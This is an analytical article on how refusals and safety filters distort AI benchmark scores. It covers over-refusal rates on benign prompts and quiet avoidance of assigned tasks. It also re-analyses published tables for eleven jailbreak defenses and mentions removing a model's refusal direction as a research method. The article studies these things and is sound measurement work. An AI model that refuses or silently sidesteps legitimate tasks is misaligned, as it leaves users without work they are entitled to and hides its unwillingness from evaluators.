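| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The headline range of 0.1% to 94.6% combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. On benign prompts alone, the range is almost as wide, from 0% to 91.5%, but 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly reports that only a minority of generally available models over-refuse legitimate science. It also found that most of the legitimate questions cautious models refused were close to dangerous topics.

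### A score for the whole product

A benchmark score obtained through an API measures the combined performance of the model, the provider's filter and any instructions or tools around them. If a filter blocks 40% of a biology test and blocked tasks count as wrong, the score cannot exceed 60%, however much the model knows.

Two results in *RefusalBench* suggest that filters produced many of the refusals by Anthropic's models. First, judges attributed 99.8% of these refusals to a safety policy. Second, varying the system prompt on a subset of the questions changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three other companies' models. A filter that is barely affected by the system prompt would produce this pattern. *RefusalBench* therefore attributes the high rates to Anthropic's access path as a whole, not to the model's weights alone.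 The jump in benign refusals from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could likewise come from a new filter, a changed model or both.

*Same Biology, Different Scores*, which compares biology tasks with and without code, reports that a model refused when it had a tool interface and stopped refusing when the researchers removed it, although the scientific content was the same. A model could therefore seem to know less biology as an agent than as a chatbot, even though its knowledge is the same.

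The product can also change while keeping the same name. LatchBio, a company that helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, tested Grok 4.6 several times after its release and found that the latest available version did significantly better on the benchmark than earlier ones. A score obtained through an API therefore needs a test date as well as a model name.

The product's score is the right one for a laboratory choosing an AI supplier, but it can mislead a regulator who wants to know what a model could do for someone who gets around its filter. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological capabilities that could be misused, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one task, whose prompt concealed a harmful purpose. Refusing was the right response, but scoring it as a failure would rank these models below weaker ones that attempted the task.

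### Separating refusal from lost quality

A researcher can estimate how much refusals reduce a model's helpfulness by comparing the model with a copy that rarely refuses. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, did this with four models. They made the copies by removing the internal direction that triggers refusals, which leaves most other abilities intact. An LLM judge chose the more helpful answer to harmless prompts that sound alarming. They define the "safety cost" as the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the copy.

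They ran the comparison in English and five other languages, where the burden was usually higher. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are very close to the boundary of what models refuse, the extra burden closely followed the extra refusals. On XSTest and the easier OR-Bench, the gap in refusals was close to zero in most settings, but the extra burden remained. Because these figures are differences from English, they show what drives the added burden on other languages, and the same pattern may not hold for the total burden.

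Yoon and colleagues also examined cases in which both versions answered. According to a second LLM, the preferred answer usually won because it was more practical or covered more, and less often because it was more accurate or clearer. A safety method can therefore make answers worse without making the model refuse. But the safety cost is measured as a win rate rather than accuracy, and LLM judges tend to favor longer and more detailed answers. Some of it may therefore be a difference in length that a user would barely mind.

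The researchers distinguish their measure from the one in *Safety Tax* (2025), where the "tax" is a loss of reasoning ability. They argue that ordinary benchmarks seldom trigger a model's safety behavior, so lower scores on them reflect broader side effects of training, such as forgotten knowledge. This is plausible for arithmetic but risky to assume in general. The biology results show that routine professional tasks can trigger many refusals, and Lowet and Kurzeja saw refusals even on a coding benchmark.

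### Unwillingness without a refusal

Some responses avoid the task without openly refusing it, so a search for refusals misses them. Dementaviciute and colleagues found many of these in a test that asks models to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. Across the fifteen models, those that refused or avoided the task more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.81).

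When only the paragraphs that supported the false claim were counted, GPT-5.6-Sol persuaded its simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. A model with one of the lower persuasion scores was therefore among the most persuasive when it complied. The 91% may be too high, because it covers only the claims the model defended, which could be the easier ones. This is the post-treatment conditioning described in the theory section.

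The researchers also compared two rules for scoring open refusals on the eight tests that were reliable enough. They either gave a refusal zero points, which measures the model as deployed, or left it out, which measures how the model performs when it is willing to do the task. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25 when refusals got zero points and 0.34 when they were left out. More than half of the difference came from one model, Claude-Fable-5.1, refusing every round of one test, so a single model that refuses consistently can noticeably change how well two benchmarks seem to agree.

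Neither rule corrects for a model that avoids a task without openly refusing it, because the model still produces a response. If a safety method might cause this, a researcher can present comparable tasks with either a sensitive or a neutral description and compare the scores.

### Tests that allow a model to decline

On factual questions, declining can be better than guessing. *SimpleQA*, a 2024 OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports the share of all questions that the model got right and, separately, the share of attempted questions that it got right. It also combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

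*F* = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*),

where *C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *A* the number attempted. Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal raises the F-score a little, because *A* falls. Replacing a right answer with a refusal lowers it, because *C* falls too. In the 100-question example from the theory section, the safer version had higher accuracy on the questions it attempted (75% compared with 70%), but its F-score is only 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the original.

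An error rate over all questions, reported alone, favors models that refuse to answer. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, refusals on factual tests reached 70%. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, gets 24 right and gets 6 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The first model's error rate is 6%, compared with 40% for the second, but one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, and it gives the user 36 fewer correct answers.

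Whether the caution is useful depends on which questions the model declines. Researchers can check how the model without the safety method answered those questions. In the 100-question example, that model got 12 of the 20 refused questions wrong (60%), compared with 30% of all questions. The refusals therefore prevented 12 wrong answers but also 8 correct ones.

### Bias tests that drop refusals

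Tests for social bias often remove refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" gives a measure of biased language little to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that the refusals can themselves be unequal treatment. They gave three small models prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Two models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones when asked how it would feel about a social situation. When asked what someone should do, it refused 58 and 33. Dropping the refusals removes this difference from the results.

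Putting the refusals back did not help. Kashif and colleagues passed every refusal to seven instruments, three based on word lists or a trained classifier and four that use LLM judges. Most of the instruments that could distinguish biased from unbiased text rated refusals as clean, because a polite refusal contains no insult. The North Korean prompts had more refusals, so including the refusals made the models look less biased against North Koreans. One word list, HurtLex, did show a larger gap, but only because it contains "can" and its software split "can't" in two. The increase disappeared without that entry.

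The remedy is to report refusal rates for each group next to the bias scores of the answers. Measuring those rates requires a reliable way to detect refusals. An early version of the researchers' search matched only straight apostrophes and missed 20 refusals, all to North Korean prompts, in which Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Missing them lowered the ratio of refusals between the two groups in the second set of prompts from 1.76 to 1.15, which would have hidden most of the difference.

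### Reporting four outcomes

The simplest correction for a capability benchmark is to report correct, wrong, refused and unparsed responses separately. In an invented example, three safety methods each lower a model's score on 100 questions from 70 to 60.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Unparsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
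| Method C | 60 | 25 | 0 | 15 |

Method A makes the model's answers worse, method B makes it refuse, and method C mainly changes the format of its answers. A developer might retrain the first model, make the second refuse less, and fix the grading script for the third. A researcher can grade the 15 unparsed responses by hand, but the 20 refused questions have no answers to grade, so the researcher has only the worst-case bounds from the theory section for those.

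In part of their study, Wintermute and colleagues use a similar scheme that separately counts correct decisions, wrong decisions, filter refusals and technical failures. Distinguishing filter refusals from model refusals is worthwhile because a provider can change a filter without retraining the model.

The four categories count a response that avoids the task without declining it as "wrong", so method A's result could come from reluctance as well as from lost ability. Partial answers don't clearly fit any category. In *RefusalBench*, 15.8% of all responses addressed the task but left out important parts or added heavy caveats. Counting these as correct rather than refused can change a score by several points, so the report should state the rule for counting them.

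### What the other corrections can recover

Scoring models only on the prompts they all answered works well when refusals are rare. But in *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 answered in only 8.5% of its runs on benign prompts, so a comparison of all 19 models on the benign prompts that every model answered in all five runs could include at most 4 of the 47 prompts.

Running the benchmark again with safeguards off recovers the answers that a filter blocked. The UK AI Security Institute does this in its tests of hacking ability to learn what a model can do if its protections fail. The resulting score describes the model but is weak evidence about the product that customers use, so a safety paper needs scores with safeguards both on and off. If the model is available only through its API, the provider also has to cooperate. If the model learned to refuse in training, a researcher can remove the refusal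 direction, as Yoon and colleagues did. This edits the model and may affect its other abilities, so they also compared the edited and original models on benign tasks.

Scoring a benchmark with two answer-extraction methods shows how much the score depends on the extraction script. If letter probabilities and written answers show very different score changes after safety training, the training has changed how the model replies, whether or not it also changed what the model knows. Agreement between the two methods is less informative, since both can miss the same thing.

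The same applies to detecting refusals. *RefusalBench* compared a phrase search with a panel of three LLM judges on 150 responses, and the two methods agreed on 97.3%. In all four disagreements, the phrase search had missed a hedged refusal. An error of that size hardly matters when one model refuses 3% of prompts and another 77%, but it could easily account for the one- or two-point loss that a typical safety paper reports.

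## A case study: eleven jailbreak defenses re-read from their published tables

Readers could settle many questions about side metrics with stored outputs, but most have only a safety paper's tables. *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports refusal rates, accuracy, token counts and latency for the same defenses, which few papers do. It therefore shows how much readers can learn by comparing tables, and the limits of that method.

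### What the paper tested

Zhang and colleagues ran eleven jailbreak defenses on six small open models. They measured refusals, tokens and latency on harmless everyday requests from Open Assistant, a public collection, and also measured refusals on XSTest. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the researchers checked 200 labels by hand. For three of the models, they also measured accuracy on GSM8K, IFEval and the health, law and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

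The table joins the results for one model, Qwen2-7B.

| Defense | What it does | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Everyday prompts fully refused | Latency | GSM8K | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.0% | 1.6% | 8.0 s | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable prompts | 14.0% | 43.3% | 8.9 s | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| LlamaGuard | Checks the answer with a second model | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.2 s | 0.80 | 0.15 |
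| Self-Exam | Has the model check its answer | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.2 s | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Self-Defend | Has the model check the request | 0.5% | 36.6% | 8.1 s | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Intention Analysis | Has the model state the user's intention first | 9.0% | 9.8% | 7.2 s | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| PriorityGoal | Tells the model to put safety first | 18.6% | 1.2% | 7.9 s | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ICD | Adds examples of refusals | 15.6% | 2.4% | 7.5 s | 0.78 | 0.48 |
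| Self-Reminder | Adds a reminder to be responsible | 18.5% | 1.6% | 8.6 s | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Self-Paraphrase | Rewrites the prompt | 19.1% | 3.2% | 9.4 s | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Retokenization | Splits the prompt into smaller tokens | 18.5% | 13.0% | 7.8 s | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers several altered copies of the prompt | 11.0% | 3.5% | 46.7 s | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The safety column doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain questions, without the disguises or strings of odd characters that attackers use. The paper also notes that the models are small, the tests are all in English, and the timings are useful only for comparing defenses with each other.

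The partial-refusal column in the refusal table seems to change meaning between models. For Phi-3.5-mini with Retokenization, the full and partial refusal rates on Open Assistant are 40.2% and 70.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so the partial rate must include full refusals. For Mistral with Self-Defend, the rates on XSTest are 80.8% and 0.0%, so the partial rate must exclude them. The analysis below therefore uses only full refusals.

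The number of prompts is also uncertain. The paper lists 1,000 prompts for Open Assistant, but its refusal rates for that dataset differ in steps of about 0.4 points, and almost all match a whole number of refusals out of 254. If the refusal rates come from 254 prompts, the token counts may come from a different set.

### Latency that follows output length

None of the calculations in the rest of this section appear in the paper. They combine its published averages.

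Mean latency divided by mean output tokens gives a time per token that no defense changes by more than 7% on any of the six models. The latency column therefore adds little information to the output-token column. A measure like ATGR would show no slowdown even for SmoothLLM on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the time per token is 55 ms with or without the defense, although responses take six times as long with it.

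Differences in latency therefore depend on how much text the system generates. The DatologyAI team's formula from the first section separates the effect of refusals from that of shorter answers, but it requires the length of a refusal. The paper doesn't report that length, so the next table assumes that refusals contain no tokens. This attributes as much of the difference to refusals as possible, if the refused prompts would otherwise have received answers of average length.

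| | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Intention Analysis | Phi-3.5-mini, Retokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 25.17 → 13.43 s | 19.47 → 10.06 s |
| Mean output | 454 → 237 tokens | 568 → 289 tokens |
| Time per token | 55 → 57 ms | 34 → 35 ms |
| Full refusals | 1.6% → 14.2% | 2.8% → 40.2% |
| Mean length of other responses | 461 → 276 tokens | 584 → 484 tokens |
| Share of the output drop due to refusals | 27% | 79% |

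Both defenses roughly halve the latency, and neither makes the model generate tokens faster. Refusals explain about a quarter of the drop for Intention Analysis and about four fifths for Retokenization. The rest comes from shorter answers, including any partial refusals. These shares assume that a refusal uses no tokens. If each refusal used 50 tokens, the shares would be 24% and 72%, so the two defenses would still differ widely.

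Users would experience these two speedups differently. With Retokenization, the model flatly refuses more than a third of the harmless requests that it didn't flatly refuse before. With Intention Analysis, most users still get an answer, but it is about 40% shorter. Whether that is a loss depends on what the model left out, which cannot be determined from token counts.

Responses may have shortened even more than the table suggests. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes a two-stage defense. The model first states the user's intention, then receives a second prompt that includes this statement and asks for the final response. If the 237 tokens cover both stages, the final response, which is the part the user reads, is shorter than 237 tokens.

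The speedup also depends on the model. Intention Analysis cut latency by 47% on DeepSeek but raised it by 32% on Llama-3.1-8B, where mean output grew from 504 to 634 tokens. Llama's full refusals also rose, from 1.6% to 9.1%, so the extra text more than offset any time saved by refusals.

LlamaGuard shows the opposite gap, with cost rising more than time. It added roughly 580 to 720 input tokens per request, but latency changed by between −0.6% and +2.4%. Models process input much faster than they generate output, so a check that mostly processes input can raise the price of a request without noticeably slowing it.

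### A filter that refuses more and writes more

The perplexity filter produces the strangest pattern in the paper. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)],

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gives to each one. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

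On Open Assistant, the defense raised full refusals to between 42.9% and 44.9%, depending on the model. Mean output rose on all six models, though it should have dropped by roughly 40% because a blocked prompt needs no generation.

| Model | Full refusals | Mean input tokens | Mean output tokens | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.6% → 43.7% | 42 → 52 | 454 → 494 | +9% |
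| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% → 44.5% | 37 → 47 | 360 → 393 | +9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% → 42.9% | 67 → 77 | 504 → 544 | +8% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% → 43.3% | 41 → 53 | 436 → 480 | +10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.8% → 44.9% | 39 → 50 | 568 → 620 | +9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.6% → 43.3% | 51 → 60 | 355 → 391 | +10% |

If both averages cover the same prompts, the filter can raise mean output length only by replacing answers with longer refusals, and those answers were hundreds of tokens long. Chance is also unlikely to explain six increases of such similar size.

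Several measurement choices could produce the pattern:

- **Averaging only the prompts that passed.** This would explain why mean input also rose, by 9 to 12 tokens. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) notes that longer sentences tend to have lower average log-perplexity, because later words are easier to predict. The filter would then block mostly short prompts, leaving longer ones that may call for longer answers.
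- **Generating an answer before discarding it.** If the software recorded the model's answer to every prompt and substituted the refusal later, mean output would match the baseline. This explains why it did not fall, but not why it rose.
- **Using different prompts or settings for the two tables.** The refusal rates could come from a run with a strict threshold and the token counts from a run with a looser one, or from another sample.

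The first explanation fits best. If it is correct, a rough calculation for DeepSeek implies that the blocked prompts averaged about 30 input tokens and would have received answers of about 400 tokens, compared with 52 and 494 for the prompts that passed. These numbers are plausible, which supports the explanation, but the paper does not specify which prompts each average covers, so it remains unconfirmed.

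The filter's latency result depends on whether the average includes blocked prompts. The published figure for DeepSeek is 27.33 s, 9% slower than the baseline. If that is the average over only the 56% of prompts that passed, and blocked prompts take almost no time, the average over all prompts is about 15.4 s, 39% faster than the baseline. Neither figure measures speed well, since time per token barely changed.

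Self-Defend has a similar mismatch on Mistral, where it fully refused 67.7% of everyday prompts but mean output rose by 7%. The output count may include the text of the safety check or answers that the system wrote and discarded.

### The same filter on exam questions

On GSM8K and all three MMLU-Pro subjects, the perplexity filter left accuracy unchanged to three decimal places for each of the three models tested. The MMLU-Pro health test has about 900 questions, so losing one correct answer would have lowered accuracy by about 0.001. The filter apparently blocked almost none of the questions in these benchmarks.

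| Prompts | Apparent effect of the filter |
|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Open Assistant) | 41 to 42 points more full refusals |
| Harmless but alarming questions (XSTest) | 10 to 14 points more full refusals |
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | About 2% of prompts blocked |
| Exam questions (GSM8K and MMLU-Pro) | No visible blocking |

The IFEval figure is inferred from an accuracy loss of 0.011 to 0.013, assuming that blocked prompts scored zero and were of average difficulty.

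Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest than on Open Assistant, but the order is reversed for this filter. A perplexity filter flags text that is hard to predict, whether or not it contains alarming words, and a short, carelessly typed request can be harder to predict than a fluent question about something dangerous. Exam questions are usually long and carefully written, so they would tend to pass.

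The filter's perfect record on capability therefore shows only that the filter does no harm to prompts it lets through, which follows from how it works, and that exam questions get through. It provides no evidence about the everyday requests that make up most of an assistant's traffic.

### Scores that fall to the guessing rate

LlamaGuard has the reverse profile. It hardly changed full refusals of everyday prompts, and it left mathematics alone, but health and law scores collapsed.

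| Model | Health | Law | MMLU-Pro mathematics | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.49 → 0.15 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

LlamaGuard checks answers after the model has written them, so it cannot have damaged the model's medical knowledge. The scores suggest that it blocked answers instead. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 83% of the benchmark's questions have ten options and that the average is 9.47, so random guessing scores about 11%. The benchmark's grading script looks for the answer with two search patterns and picks an option at random if both fail. A refusal message contains no answer letter, so a model whose every answer was blocked would score about 11% instead of zero.

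Let *q* be the share of answers that the script could not read and *s* the model's normal score. The expected score is then

(1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × 0.11.

For the health results, this gives a *q* of about 90% on all three models. The law scores are at or slightly below the guessing rate, which implies that the script read almost no real answers. If Zhang and colleagues instead counted unreadable answers as wrong, the lost share would be 61% to 72%. The paper doesn't say which rule they used.

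The random fallback normally has little effect on the score. *ABCD* (2026), which adapts the same search patterns, reports needing its own substitute for the fallback only once across all the models it tested on MMLU-Pro. But if a defense replaces answers with a fixed message, most of the score could come from the fallback.

Blocking is a plausible reason for the unreadable answers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 policy has a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which would cover health and law but not arithmetic. However, Zhang and colleagues do not name the version they used. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small version, Llama-Guard-3-1B, blocked only 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. That test covered questions instead of answers, but the rate is far below 90%.

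Other rows suggest a problem with formatting or scoring. On Llama, Retokenization, Self-Defend and Self-Reminder also lowered the health score to 0.14 or 0.15, and Self-Reminder lowered the law score to 0.09. Self-Reminder only adds text to the prompt and has no filter that could block an answer. Such different methods are unlikely to damage a model's medical ability equally. It is more likely that the scoring script could read few of the answers produced with each defense.

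PriorityGoal scored 0.07 on health with both Llama and Qwen2, which is too low for random guessing over 900 questions. On Qwen2, it also cut the GSM8K score from 0.80 to 0.02 while fully refusing only 1.2% of everyday prompts. Both results could come from a format that the script parses incorrectly or from a prompt that makes the model treat exam questions as dangerous.

Answer format has affected this kind of test before. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found that one defense, Safe-Unlearn, improved Mistral's accuracy. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they saw that the model had become better at replying in the expected format, not more capable. Reading the raw outputs would also settle the LlamaGuard question in about an hour. Counting the correct, wrong, refused and unparsed answers would identify the problem, and LlamaGuard's verdicts would show whether it had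 blocked any answers as specialized advice.

### Is the perplexity filter a safe default?

Zhang and colleagues advise developers of general-purpose assistants that simple rules such as the perplexity filter are "often the safest default". The filter preserved accuracy better than any other defense and had a much smaller token overhead than SmoothLLM. It is also practical, because measuring perplexity needs only a small language model and no extra generation.

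The refusal column gives a strong reason not to use the filter. With it, Llama would fully refuse 429 of every 1,000 everyday requests, compared with 16 without it. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that rule-based checks are the most prone to over-refusal, but its advice for general assistants mentions only capability, cost and "acceptable baseline filtering".

The safety table gives little support for that last phrase. The filter lowered acceptance of unsafe prompts by one point or less on five models and by 3.5 points on Phi. But acceptance rose by about 2 points on DeepSeek and Gemma with LlamaGuard added, even though LlamaGuard can only block answers, so differences of that size are probably noise. The filter is meant to stop attacks such as GCG, as it did in the SafeDecoding experiments, but this test included no such attacks.

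A different threshold might make the filter usable. Xu and colleagues compute perplexity with GPT-2 and set the threshold at the highest value for any harmful request in AdvBench, and *SafeBehavior* (2025) does the same. This rule comes from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues. They measured perplexity with the chat models themselves, and the filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, or 8.9% when it checked ten-token windows. They considered dropping one in ten harmless requests "untenable". The rate here is about four times that, and because Zhang and colleagues give no threshold, the cause could be a strict setting, a different language model or the brevity of the prompts.

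*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) instead chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate on harmless emails and derives the threshold from it. It warns that one threshold may not suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity. An operator would therefore need to calibrate the filter on its own traffic. Jain and colleagues also suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defense instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm would cause only a small delay.

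From the published figures, LlamaGuard looks like a better default for everyday requests, with full refusals of 2% to 3% on the models where the rate is clear. But that recommendation depends on what caused the unexplained health and law scores. They may come from the grading script, which would not affect users, but if they reflect real blocking, an assistant with LlamaGuard could withhold most of its medical and legal answers.

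### Columns that would have resolved the doubts

According to the paper's ethics statement, the code and evaluation logs have been released, but according to an appendix, the code and benchmark data will be released on acceptance. No logs, repository or revised version appear to be public as of early December 2026. Most of the missing columns would be easy to fill in from the logs.

| Doubt | Column or detail that would resolve it |
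|---|---|
| Did refusals or shorter answers reduce latency? | Mean output tokens for refusals and for answers, separately |
| Why did the perplexity filter raise mean output? | Number of prompts in each average, and how many of them the filter blocked |
| Why did it refuse over 40% of everyday prompts? | The threshold, the language model behind it, and the share of each benchmark flagged |
| Did LlamaGuard block the health and law answers? | Correct, wrong, refused and unparsed answers, with the filter's verdicts |
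| Does a score near 10% come from guessing? | Number of answers that the grading script chose at random |
| Do the defenses stop jailbreaks? | Success rates for actual attacks, with and without each defense |

Only the last row would require new experiments.
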